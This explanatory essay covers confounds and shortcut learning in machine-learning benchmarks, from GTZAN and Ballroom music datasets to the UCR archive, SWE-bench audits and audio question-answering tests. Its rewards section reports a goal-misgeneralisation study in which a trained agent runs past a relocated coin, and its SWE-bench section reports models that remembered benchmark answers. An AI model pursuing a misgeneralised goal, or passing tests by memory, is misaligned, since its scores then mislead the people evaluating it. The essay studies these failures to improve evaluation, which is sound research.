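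This showed that the inaudible sound contained enough information, but not that the original systems used it. So they removed everything below 20 Hz from the test recordings, checked that they could not hear the difference, and gave these recordings to the systems they had already trained. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, averaged over the ten genres.

| Description of the sound | Random split | Random split, filtered | Separate artists | Separate artists, filtered |
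|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in 84 frequency bands | 78.0 | 39.2 | 53.3 | 30.1 |
| Scattering, one layer | 79.2 | 31.6 | 55.0 | 22.4 |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.0 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.6 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 53.2 |

A rumble that people cannot hear is not a proper cue for genre, however genre is defined. This case is clearer than that of tempo, which a dancer can reasonably argue is a proper cue.

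The size of the fall is harder to interpret. With separate artists, the 12 inaudible bands alone gave only 22.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Yet removing them lowered the one-layer system's score by more than 32 points. The system may have used them in combination with audible sound. The filtering may also have disrupted the system, because it had not been trained on recordings with almost nothing in these bands. In that case, the drop reflects both the unfamiliar input and how much the system had gained from the rumble. Training on filtered recordings would separate the two effects.

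### How much does a confound contribute?

Splitting the data so that no artist appears in both the training and test sets changes both sets, so it also produces a different system. One therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 79% to 55% comes from harder test recordings and how much from poorer training.

In their 2019 paper, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues solve this by testing each trained system twice. They draw a training set from GTZAN at random, allowing repeats, and use the recordings that were never drawn, roughly a third of the total, as the ordinary test set. They make a second test set by removing from the first every recording whose artist also appears in the training set. If this would leave fewer than ten recordings of a genre, they hold some artists back before drawing the training set. This was almost always necessary for the blues recordings, which come from nine artists.

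They did this 40 times for each of 96 combinations of sound description and learning method, for a total of 3,840 systems. Removing the familiar artists lowered the scores by 8.5 percentage points on average. To check whether the smaller size of the second test set caused the drop, they also removed recordings at random. Slightly more than half of the scores stayed the same or rose after random removal, as one would expect, compared with only 12.8% after removal by artist.

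The average hides large differences. Blues lost 19 points, more than half its score, while disco, classical and metal each lost less than a tenth of theirs. A straight line describes the systems fairly well:

score with new artists ≈ 0.71 × ordinary score + 0.03.

A system that scores 60% on an ordinary test would therefore score about 46% with new artists. Systems with higher scores lose more points, so a reader can't correct published results by subtracting a fixed amount.

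Filtering out the inaudible sound lowered the scores by 9.8 points on average, but hardly any system's loss was close to that. Systems that used scattering lost between 41% and 57% of their score. None of the others lost more than 4%, since some of the usual descriptions of sound don't contain the filtered frequencies. Hip hop lost the least of all the genres, which is evidence against the idea that the filter removed very deep drums that belong to the style.

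The two confounds also affected rankings differently. Judging by the rank correlations in the paper, removing familiar artists would reverse the order of about one pair of systems in 20, and filtering would reverse about one pair in four. Sturm had found earlier that separating artists removed one method's lead over two others. The findings are compatible because the 2019 comparison deliberately includes some very poor methods, which stay at the bottom on any test set. Even a small disturbance can change the order of methods with similar scores.

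When they applied both interventions, the scattering systems lost less than the sum of the separate losses. They conclude that the confounds overlap, and suggest that records by one artist have similar recording conditions. This is plausible, but the smaller joint loss doesn't establish it. Suppose that new artists reduce a score to 70% of its value, and filtering independently halves it. A system scoring 60% would drop to 42% with new artists, to 30% with filtering and to 21% with both. The separate losses add up to 48 points and the joint loss is only 39, even though the two effects are independent. They found that the artist effect is proportional, which is a reason to compare ratios instead of differences.

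### Notes between the piano keys

Tuning is another property that listeners ignore when they name a genre. Orchestras and synthesisers usually tune the A above middle C to 440 Hz, but old instruments or a cold room can shift it. Qin and Lerch, in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, trained a neural network on GTZAN and on a collection of 8,000 clips in eight genres. They shifted the test recordings up and down by as much as five semitones, in increments of four to six per semitone. A semitone is the interval between neighbouring piano keys.

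Accuracy was highest for the unshifted music, at about 88% on GTZAN and 62% on the other collection, and tended to fall as the shift grew. Some decline is to be expected, because large shifts make instruments sound unnatural and the software leaves audible traces. But accuracy also varied regularly, peaking when the shift was a whole number of semitones and dipping halfway between. A shift of one semitone moves every note onto the frequency of another note in the same tuning, while a shift of half a semitone moves every note to a frequency between two notes.

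This pattern is better evidence than a simple decline because a half-semitone shift alters the recording less than a whole-semitone shift does. If damage from the software were the cause, the smaller shift should do less harm. In Sturm's test of a dance system, pitch changes served as a control, and the system hardly reacted to them. The same manipulation can therefore be a control for one system and the main experiment for another.

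Qin and Lerch say that the network uses tuning information, but their experiment shows only that its answers depend on tuning. The network may have learned that certain tunings go with certain genres. Or it may have learned to recognise instruments and chords only at the frequencies where they occurred in training, and so do worse at other frequencies, even if every genre has the same tuning. Pop showed the pattern strongly, while jazz was less affected by pitch shifts in general. Qin and Lerch attribute the jazz result partly to acoustic instruments having more varied tunings, which would make the network less sensitive to pitch shifts in jazz in either case. Measuring each recording's tuning and trying to predict its genre from that alone would help to decide between the two explanations.

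### Cheaper checks

Testing with only part of the input is often the easiest place to start. Ballroom's tempo annotations and GTZAN's inaudible bands each reproduced a large share of the labels on their own, which is the most direct evidence in these studies that a shortcut exists. Such a test doesn't show whether a given system uses the shortcut. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a cue may work only in combination with another. Suppose that the label is A when two yes-or-no properties match and B when they differ, and that all four combinations are equally common. The two properties together then predict the label perfectly, although either one alone predicts it no better than chance.

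Reading the errors takes even less work. When Sturm trained his two genre systems ten times on different parts of GTZAN, AdaBFFs labelled ABBA's "Dancing Queen" as rock every time, SRCAM consistently labelled "Kung Fu Fighting" as hip hop, and both always labelled a Rolling Stones song as disco. Such mistakes can raise the suspicion that a system has learned something other than genre. But a good confound mostly produces right answers, so the errors show only the cases where it failed.

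Separating artists or albums controls for a cue even when nobody knows how that cue sounds. It can't control for what different artists share, such as a studio, a record label or a file format. In GTZAN, the systems still lost a large part of their score when the researchers applied the 20 Hz filter after separating the artists. The separation also has to cover every stage of the work, including the choice of which measurements to use. Vatolkin, Rudolph and Weihs (2015), in *Evaluation of Album Effect for Feature Selection in Music Genre Recognition*, point out that this choice can itself lead to over-optimisation when the data used for it differ too much from the independent test data.

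Testing on a new collection makes a "horse" less likely if that collection has a different origin from the training data. In reply to Sturm, the researcher Thibault Langlois proposed training on a very large collection and testing on a separate one for this purpose. But a confound can persist across collections of any size if they share a source, and Ballroom and its successor came from the same shop. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues also note that a fall in the score isn't enough to identify its cause.

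Explanation methods are meant to show what a system used in a particular recording. A common type, which Mishra, Sturm and Dixon adapted to music in 2017, removes different pieces of the input, such as a second of sound or a range of frequencies, and records how the system's confidence changes. It then fits a simple formula to these results and ranks the pieces by importance. Unlike an intervention, it doesn't require anyone to guess the cue first. Such a method could have pointed to the bands below 20 Hz if its designer had included them among the pieces.

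Tempo would be much harder to find in this way because both tempo and rhythmic pattern are relations between drum strokes. An explanation that highlights the drums in a cha cha is equally consistent with a rule based on either one. The simple formula also approximates the system only near one recording, and dividing the sound differently may change the ranking. Removing pieces leaves gaps in the recording, and the system may react oddly to them. An explanation is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

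### When an intervention misleads

Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot uncover a confound that nobody suspects. A system could pass tests for tempo, artist, tuning and inaudible sound, and still depend on how a website compressed its files.

A failed test can also mislead, especially when the experimenter has searched for the smallest change that makes the system fail. Sturm and Flexer write that slight, irrelevant changes to the sound can reveal what a system relies on. This holds when the experimenter can name the change and predict its effect, as when a system labels a cha cha as a tango once the recording is sped up to a tango's tempo. It is less clear when the change was found by trial and error.

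Imperceptible changes to the input can fool a system partly because their effects add up. Suppose a system multiplies each of its n input numbers by a weight of size w and adds the results. Changing every number by a tiny amount ε, each in the direction that raises the sum, increases the sum by n × ε × w. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically moves by only √n × ε × w. For ten seconds of sound, or 220,500 numbers, the targeted change is about 470 times as effective as a random one of the same size. Real networks are not this simple, but Qin and Lerch report that research on images suggests a similar explanation for them.

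A system could thus respond to rhythm on every ordinary recording and still fail on recordings altered specifically to defeat it. That would be a weakness, particularly if anyone had a motive to exploit it, but it would not mean that the system's normal answers depend on tempo or loudness. Applying one fixed change to all the recordings, as Sturm and Flexer did when they stretched their test set, avoids this problem.

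Time-stretching a recording doesn't avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The best material for that is real music that breaks the correlation between dance and tempo. The rumbas in the Ballroom dataset range from 73 to 145 BPM, so a few of them already have the tempo of another dance without any processing. Such recordings are rarer when the confound is stronger. Musicians can make more by playing a rumba at the speed of a quickstep, but this takes much more work than stretching a file.

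## How common is the gap outside music and in current AI benchmarks?

An intervention tests only the cues that somebody suspects. Researchers can also trace a dataset's labels back to the study that produced the data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) did this for all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for programs that classify time series, which are ordered measurements such as a heartbeat trace or a day's electricity use. In one of the source studies, researchers recorded pigs before and during induced bleeding to find out whether signals such as airway pressure could reveal the bleeding early. The archive has three datasets from this study, and in all three the label is which of 52 pigs produced the recording.

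A program that tells the pigs apart perfectly has learned the concept behind the labels, but it may be useless for detecting bleeding. The fault here is a wrong target, because the labels stand for a different concept from the one that matters to people who rely on the score. Confounded data is a different fault, in which the labels stand for the intended concept but another property also predicts them, as the sound of Bob Marley's records predicts "Reggae" in GTZAN. A third fault is faulty scoring, which counts right answers as wrong or wrong answers as right.

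A dataset can have more than one of these faults, and each fault needs a different fix. A bleeding detector needs new labels, a confounded dataset needs examples that break the correlation, and a faulty score may need only better marking. The audits described below each cover one archive or one type of benchmark, so their percentages don't give a rate for machine learning as a whole.

### Where the UCR archive's labels come from

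For each dataset, Swelam and colleagues recorded what the source study was trying to predict, how the archive's label relates to that, and how the data was split into training and test sets. AI agents drafted these records from the source publications. They had to quote the decisive sentence and were not allowed to fill gaps from general knowledge. Other agents checked the quotations and worked out the verdicts again. The researchers decided only the cases where the agents disagreed or had low confidence, so a confident mistake shared by all the agents could have survived. But they published the evidence for every verdict, so anyone who knows a dataset better can contest it.

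They concluded that 52 of the 128 datasets pose no real prediction problem, and identified four ways in which this happened.

| Origin of the label | Datasets | Example of a label | Purpose of the source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of the recording | 13 | Which of two dates, five days apart, a heartbeat trace comes from | One person's clinical recording, with no documented prediction task |
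| The identity of the source | 14 | Which of four people produced a heartbeat trace | Finding the place and extent of heart damage |
| A task the archive substituted or defined | 13 | Whether a signal is a whole house's electricity use or that of two appliances | Monitoring a home's electricity use |
| A toy task | 17 | Whether an actor draws a gun or points | A demonstration that the archive's curators staged |

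The numbers add up to 57 because five datasets appear in two rows.

Swelam and colleagues caution that a derived label does not by itself make a task invalid. Three of the 52 datasets contain hand movements that researchers collected to identify the person holding a game controller. The archive labels them by gesture instead, and recognising gestures is a useful problem regardless of who first posed it. It is much harder to see who would need to know on which of two dates a heartbeat was recorded. Some of the 52 are therefore better tests than others. They also don't represent 52 independent decisions, since the pig study and the gesture study each supplied three datasets. On the other hand, the count may be too low, because four datasets with undocumented origins were treated as real tasks.

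The archive's curators knew that many of their datasets did not reflect real applications. Such a collection can still be useful for comparing algorithms, but the average score is not a reliable sign of how well a method would work in a hospital or a factory. Only 38 of the 128 datasets both pose a real task and contain measurements made over time. Another 38 pose a real task but contain other ordered data, such as the outline of a leaf or the spectrum of a chemical sample.

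Even when measurements are made over time, a program may not need to know their order. Swelam and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who rearranged the points of every series in the same arbitrary order. This destroys patterns such as a rise followed by a fall, but leaves each measurement in a predictable place. Accuracy hardly changed on about a third of the 112 datasets. A good score on those datasets is therefore no evidence that a program uses the original order, though the experiment doesn't prove that programs ignore it when it is available.

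### Test items that are not new

In 41 of the 128 datasets, the test set is not independent of the training set. In 17 of these, at least one test series duplicates a training series. In the other 24, the two sets share a source in a way that undermines the test. For example, one dataset contains muscle signals from five people grasping objects. All five appear in both sets, so the score doesn't show whether a program can recognise a new person's grasp. GTZAN has the same problem when the same artists appear in both sets.

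Duplicates affect scores more in some datasets than in others. Swelam and colleagues tested the MiniRocket classifier separately on test series with and without a copy in the training set. In the Crop dataset, 2,753 of the 16,800 test series have a copy. MiniRocket got 99.2% of these right and 72.2% of the rest. Its overall score is therefore about 76.6%, more than four points higher than its score on the series without copies. In PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series have a copy, a much larger share, but the copies make almost no difference because MiniRocket got 99.1% of the other series right. Duplicates can even lower a score when identical series have conflicting labels.

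The count of 41 is probably too low, because Swelam and colleagues could not find the information they needed to check the split for another 65 datasets. They could confirm separate sources for only seven datasets.

### Shortcuts in images and games

Researchers had described confounded data under other names well before these audits. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) uses "shortcut" for a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that did much worse on scans from new hospitals. The system could recognise a hospital by a metal marker on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

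In the same year, D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random starting values. The resulting models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but differed much more on harder tests, such as photographs of the eye from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer therefore could not use the ordinary score to decide which model to trust with the new camera.

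The same gap can arise when a program learns from rewards instead of labels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program usually ran past it to the end. It could still run and jump well but went to the wrong place, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

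Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. The equivalent for the Ballroom dataset would be adding rumbas at a quickstep's speed.

More recent studies have found confounds that come from outside a benchmark's own data. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of public text. That text may contain the answer to a test item, or enough information about the world for the model to guess it.

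### Benchmarks without an agreed concept

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks to see whether their scores support claims about the abilities they are meant to measure. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers decided which to include. The reviewers then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which task it used, how it was scored and what its creators claimed. In a well-known mathematics benchmark, for instance, the concept is reasoning in several steps, the task is school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that match exactly.

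The creators of 78.2% of the benchmarks defined the concept, so about 22% of the benchmarks had no definition. The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, because the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. That is about 37% of all the benchmarks. Only about 41% therefore had a definition that is widely accepted. (A later passage in the review gives 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, but the results section makes clear that it refers to those with definitions.)

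These figures are approximate because deciding whether a definition is contested takes judgement. Two reviewers separately examined 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that need sound or video, and the newest ones appeared after its cutoff.

A benchmark for a contested concept, such as whether a chatbot is harmless, can still be useful if its creators choose one definition and state it. Without any definition, users cannot tell whether a wrong answer shows a lack of ability, a problem that also arises with the Led Zeppelin songs in GTZAN.

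Bean and colleagues also found conditions in which confounds can easily arise. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the test items came from datasets that happened to be at hand, and in another 27.0% some of them did. For example, an exam written for students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on it and still fail at the same kind of problem with larger numbers. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to answer in a fixed format such as a structured data file, so a correct answer can lose marks for its layout.

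In 53.4% of the papers, the benchmark's creators offered some evidence that it measures its intended concept. Readers of the rest have to assume that it does. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Neither figure shows how many of the scores are misleading, because a benchmark can be sound even if nobody has given evidence for it.

### Tests that reject correct programs

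SWE-bench tests whether language models can repair software. Each problem gives the model a description of a fault and the program's code, both taken from a public project. The model changes the code, and hidden automatic tests check the result. The first version had many unclear descriptions and unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

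Three engineers had checked each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, but many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked these 138 because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI did not re-examine may contain more.

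In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the description does not mention. In one case, they call a new function named `get_annotation`, but nothing in the description suggests that name, so a correct repair that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for work beyond what the description asks for. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other faults that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

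The stated task is to repair the fault described, but to pass these tests a model must also guess what one particular programmer did. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve without knowing that, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A score above the limit would be a reason for suspicion, as with Sturm's estimate of a perfect score on GTZAN.

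OpenAI had already found such a reason below the limit. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description.

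This confounds the data, because a model gets the same score for remembering a repair as for working it out. Remembering also makes the faulty tests harder to notice, because a model that remembers the original code knows the name of the missing function and passes a test when failing it could have exposed the fault.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, five for each task, identified 249.

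Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them, because the tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. If 249 tasks are broken, only 65.9% of the benchmark is sound, so the model with the top score of 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. With the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 7.7%. The model could have passed these tasks through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory, and we can't tell which from the score.

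OpenAI has an interest in attributing its models' failures to the benchmark, and it began the first audit with problems that one of its models had failed. But it published examples that any programmer can check. Its finding that its models had seen some of the answers also counts against its own earlier scores.

### GTZAN and Ballroom today

Researchers still use GTZAN and Ballroom to evaluate music systems, under several task names. *Music Similarity Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings* (Grafinger, Widmer and Schlüter, 2026) uses Ballroom to tune a measure of how similar two recordings sound, by counting how many of each recording's closest matches share its label. The paper introduces Ballroom as a genre classification dataset, but later describes it as "focused on differentiating rhythm or tempo". Both descriptions are broader than the task in the 2004 paper, which Widmer also co-wrote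 and which used Ballroom to study rhythmic patterns with the tempo removed.

The description influenced the design of Grafinger and colleagues' system, which takes its measurements from one of the 72 layers of a network that generates music. Layer 42 gave the best results on Ballroom and layer 36 on another collection. They chose layer 36, partly to avoid a measure that depends too much on rhythm. An older system did worse on Ballroom than every other method they compared, and they suspect that its three-second windows are too short to capture rhythm. That is plausible, but the low score alone doesn't show whether the system fails to capture the rhythm or the tempo.

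Researchers also use both collections for beat tracking. *Can Music Generation Models Tap Along?* (2026) describes systems trained partly on Ballroom and tested on 999 recordings from GTZAN. *CASM* (2026) reports a similar setup. *CMI-Bench* (2025), a collection of tests for models that combine sound and language, uses GTZAN for both genre classification and downbeat tracking (finding the first beat of each bar). *Frequency-Aware Self-Supervised Music Representation Learning* (2026) also covers both genre and beats, and *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) uses GTZAN recordings to test whether a system can identify the musical key.

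These newer tasks avoid the worst problem with GTZAN's genre labels because they use beat or key annotations of the same recordings, which musicians can check much more easily than a label like "Rock". Some ambiguity remains, since two people may tap along with the same song at different speeds. *CASM* therefore reports two scores. One accepts only the annotated speed, and the other also accepts half or double speed and tapping off the beat. Readers can then see how much of the error comes from this ambiguity.

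Researchers still test genre classification on GTZAN. *ResMamba* (2026) reports dividing 999 usable tracks into five parts with the same proportion of each genre. This leaves out only one unreadable file, so the data must still contain nearly all the repetitions that Sturm found. Keeping the genres in proportion doesn't stop copies of a recording, or recordings by the same artist, from ending up in both the training and the test set. The paper's results on a second collection help, but they do not correct the GTZAN score.

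Sometimes a paper even misstates where the recordings came from. *Harmony-Aware Music-driven Motion Synthesis with Perceptual Constraint on UGC Datasets* (2025) uses Ballroom as music for computer-generated dancing, and describes it as 698 clips from online dance videos in seven categories. The clips came from a ballroom dancing website's music collection, and the seven categories match Sturm's version of the labels, not the original eight. The error may not matter for generating dance movements, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know why the tempos are so regular.

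### Answering questions about music without hearing it

Newer benchmarks often ask a model multiple-choice questions about a recording. For MuChoMusic, one of the best known, a language model wrote the questions from people's descriptions of the music, and people checked them. Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (*Are you really listening?*, 2025) gave these questions to 11 language models that cannot process sound. Eight of the 11 got more than half right, and the best got 56.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

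One question asks which genre best describes the music and offers acoustic folk, techno, "Features acoustic guitars" and indie folk. Ten of the 11 models correctly chose indie folk without the recording. Several recognised that the third option is not a genre but used it as evidence that the music was folk. To help with error analysis, the benchmark deliberately includes wrong answers that are true of the recording but don't answer the question, and these gave the models information about music they could not hear.

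Models that do process sound often kept most of their score when Zang and colleagues replaced the music with noise. One, OpenMU, scored lower with the music than the text-only model its developers built it from. The ranking was therefore little evidence of which system could use information from the audio.

To fix this, Zang and colleagues kept the questions and right answers but replaced the wrong ones. They measured how strongly the wrong answers attract a text-only model:

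perceptual index = probability given to the wrong answers / probability given to all the answers.

A model that guesses evenly among four answers has an index of 0.75. The original benchmark averaged 0.43, which means that the text model favoured the right answers, and the new version averaged 0.86. On the new version, text-only models scored close to chance, and models that process sound fell to about chance or below when given only noise. OpenMU now outscored the text-only model it was derived from. An index above 0.75 also means that the new answers mislead text models, so their low scores don't come only from missing information.

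Replacing the wrong answer options cannot fix a question that is itself flawed. For two questions, the stored right answer is "Not specified in the description", although the models never receive a description. This faulty scoring would penalise even a perfect listener.

Having experts write the questions helps only partly. For *HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026), three experts in music theory wrote 320 questions and answered one another's without seeing the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, still got 42.7% right from the text alone. One question refers to a "very popular type of synthesizer sound", which favours the only option that names a popular sound. On the questions that require the most musical training, the model got 50.5% right with the recording and 50.0% without it. There are only about 55 of these questions, but hearing the music should matter most for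 them.

For *PianoBench*, Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues (2026) used language models to help write 250 questions from teachers' comments in piano lesson videos. They chose wrong answers that a text-only model was likely to choose, and checked the questions by listening. Models still answered between 41.2% and 63.6% of the questions correctly without any music. Bradshaw and colleagues suspect that the person who made the final choice of wrong answers introduced new clues.

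A model's score with the recording should therefore be compared to its score without it. The last column of the table gives the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement. A model that scores 60% without the recording and 80% with it gains 20 of a possible 40 points, or 50%.

| Benchmark and model | Without music | With music | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumMusQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.7% | 55.9% | 23% |
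| HumMusQA, Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.0% | 64.3% | 33% |
| PianoBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 63.6% | 80.4% | 46% |
| PianoBench, Qwen 3 Omni | 44.8% | 49.2% | 8% |
| PianoBench, Gemma 4 12B | 44.8% | 45.2% | 1% |

The first row compares the recording with no audio, and the second compares it with silent audio. The Qwen 3 Omni figures are for the version that answers without reasoning first. The calculation is rough because music can also turn a right guess into a wrong answer, but it shows that similar scores can depend on the sound to very different degrees. Almost none of Gemma's 45.2% on PianoBench comes from the sound, even though the score looks well above chance.

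Bradshaw and colleagues also gave models the notes as a written list, with the pitch, loudness, start and length of each. The score of GPT-6 Astra, which received no audio, rose from 56.8% to 93.2%. Most of the questions are therefore answerable, and much of the difficulty for other models is in getting the notes from the sound. Of the 17 questions that Astra got wrong, four had errors in the transcribed notes and one had a wrong stored answer, so nearly a third of its errors may be due to flaws in the benchmark.

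A low score without the music does not always show that a benchmark requires listening. On *Jamendo-MT-QA* (2026), whose questions compare pairs of recordings, a language model that received only each track's genre, speed and type of voice scored 12.9%, while random guessing would give 34.3%. *Jamendo-MT-QA* presents this as confirmation that the questions require real musical understanding. But a model that scores so far below chance is not making its best guess. Zang and colleagues found that text-only models often declined to answer until the instructions told them to guess, and the same may have happened here. A written description of each track raised the score to 65.6%, so the questions do require information about the music, but a model can get much of it from text.

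Scoring can fail when models answer in their own words. The MusicQA benchmark scores a model's reply by how similar its text is to a stored reply. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) tested this scoring by pairing each question with an unrelated recording from the same collection. If the score measured understanding, every model should have done better with the right recording. The paper concludes that the comparison has "no discriminative power", since a reply can resemble the stored text without being based on the music.

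## What must a specification of the concept contain?

Suppose somebody slows a waltz by 10%, from 87 BPM to about 78 BPM, and a dance classifier still answers "Waltz". The labels in the Ballroom dataset do not settle whether this answer is right because, as Sturm and Flexer point out, they can stand for the rhythm of the music, the dance people perform to it, or the strict tempo that competitions require. The slowed recording still has the rhythm of a waltz, but it is too slow for a competition. An evaluator therefore needs more than the name of the intended concept to mark the answer right or wrong.

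### The parts of a use case

*Formalizing the Problem of Music Description* (Sturm, Bardeli and colleagues, 2014) lists what researchers have to state before they can build or test a system that describes music. It calls the complete statement a use case.

A specification starts with the music universe, Ω, the set of music that the task is about. Its members are intangible, so one can point to a printed score of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but not to the symphony itself. The recording universe, RΩ, contains tangible records of that music, such as scores and sound files, which are all a system can work with. The same piece may have many recordings, so whoever defines a use case has to choose whether the task concerns a piece or one performance of it.

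The next two parts fix the possible answers. The vocabulary, V, is a set of symbols such as words or numbers. The semantic rule, A, is a condition that a sequence of symbols either meets or fails, for example that it has exactly one symbol. The permitted descriptions are all the sequences that meet it:

U = {s = (v₁, …, vₙ) : every vᵢ is in V, and A(s) is true}.

A system is then a function that gives each recording one permitted description:

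S : RΩ → U.

Most systems turn a recording r into a description S(r) in two steps. A feature extractor E turns the recording into measurements, and a classifier C turns the measurements into the description, so S(r) = C(E(r)).

The last part of a use case is its success criteria. They state which descriptions are acceptable for which recordings, and may also limit the time or memory that a system uses. Sturm and colleagues use a small invented task to show how much depends on these criteria. The music consists of performances by Buckwheat Zydeco, Vivaldi's *The Four Seasons* and traditional Beijing opera, and a system may label a recording "Blues" or "Classical", or give it no label. One criterion is that all the Buckwheat Zydeco recordings get "Blues", all the Vivaldi gets "Classical" and the opera gets no label. Another is that the Buckwheat Zydeco and Vivaldi recordings always get either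 label, while the opera gets one with a probability below 0.1. A system that labels Vivaldi "Blues" fails under the first criterion but can succeed under the second.

Sturm applies the scheme to Shazam, a service that identifies a song from a few seconds of sound.

| Part of the use case | Shazam |
|---|---|
| Music universe (Ω) | Music exactly as it appears on the recordings in Shazam's database |
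| Recording universe (RΩ) | All ten-second audio recordings of that music |
| Permitted descriptions (U) | A single token with the artist, song title, album title and other details |
| Success criteria | Correct answers in poor recording conditions, or higher revenue from music sales |

Shazam's feature extractor reduces the ten seconds to a set of points in time and frequency, and its classifier searches the database for matching points. Under this use case, Ω contains music only as it sounds on particular recordings. A band's live performance of a song therefore has no right answer, even if the studio version is in the database, so failing to identify it is a limit of the task rather than a system error.

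Anyone with a noisy room and some known songs can test the first success criterion in the last row. The second is about revenue, which also depends on prices and advertising, so the company could meet it with a worse system.

### Three specifications of "Waltz"

For the slowed waltz, let V contain only the word "Waltz", and let A allow either that word or an empty answer. The three meanings of Ballroom's labels then give three use cases that permit the same descriptions.

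| | Rhythmic pattern | Competition music | A community's genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Three beats to the bar, with the relative timing and accents of a waltz | Music for the waltz at 84 to 90 BPM | Whatever a named group of people call a waltz |
| What must not matter | Tempo within stated limits, instruments, recording quality | Instruments, melody, recording quality | Only what the group itself ignores |
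| Who decides | A musician with the notated pattern | An official with the rules and a stopwatch | A majority of the group |
| Right answer at 87 BPM | "Waltz" | "Waltz" | "Waltz", if the group agrees |
| Right answer at 78 BPM | "Waltz" | No label | Unknown until somebody asks the group |

The first specification needs limits on tempo because a pattern is not recognizable at every speed. A bar of three beats lasts two seconds at 90 BPM but 20 seconds at 9 BPM, and few listeners would hear a waltz at the slower tempo. The exact limits are partly arbitrary, but any reasonable range would include 78 BPM.

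Under the second specification, a waltz at 87 BPM stops being eligible if its tempo changes by about 3.5% in either direction. A system must therefore be sensitive to small tempo changes, although this sensitivity counted against Pikrakis's system as a recogniser of rhythm. A march at 87 BPM is also within the tempo range, so the specification must also state how to recognise that the music is for a waltz, by its pattern or by what dancers would do to it.

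Suppose the group in the third specification is the people who labelled recordings for the ballroom website. The slowest waltz that Dixon and colleagues measured in Ballroom has a tempo of 78 BPM, so the labellers accepted at least one waltz at about that speed. They would probably accept the slowed waltz too, but we would have to ask them to find out. One answer from each person may not be enough. Sturm and Flexer report that when people judge how similar pieces of music are, they agree with their own earlier judgements only slightly more than with other people's.

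The choice of specification can reverse a score. Suppose 100 recordings have the waltz pattern and a tempo of 84 to 90 BPM, and are then slowed by 10%, to between 75.6 and 81 BPM. A system that labels them all "Waltz" scores 100% if the specification requires only the pattern, and 0% if it also requires the original tempo range. A system that recognises the pattern but withholds the label when the tempo is outside that range scores 0% under the first specification and 100% under the second.

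The same holds for published results. Sturm stretched each of his test recordings to 32 lengths, from 15% shorter to 15% longer, and the system gave 66% of the resulting waltzes their stored label. If "Waltz" means the pattern, about a third of the answers are wrong. If it means competition music, many of the other two thirds are wrong too, since most changes in that range take a waltz outside the permitted tempos. But his system had to choose one of seven labels for every recording, so the rule A excluded the right answer for a waltz that was too slow.

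### What a complete use case can leave open

A use case can be complete and still allow a "horse", depending on its success criteria. Suppose somebody specifies the Ballroom recordings, the seven labels and at least 90% agreement with the ground truth. Pikrakis's system, which got 92%, meets these criteria whatever it relies on. The specification is honest, but success under it doesn't support any claim about rhythm.

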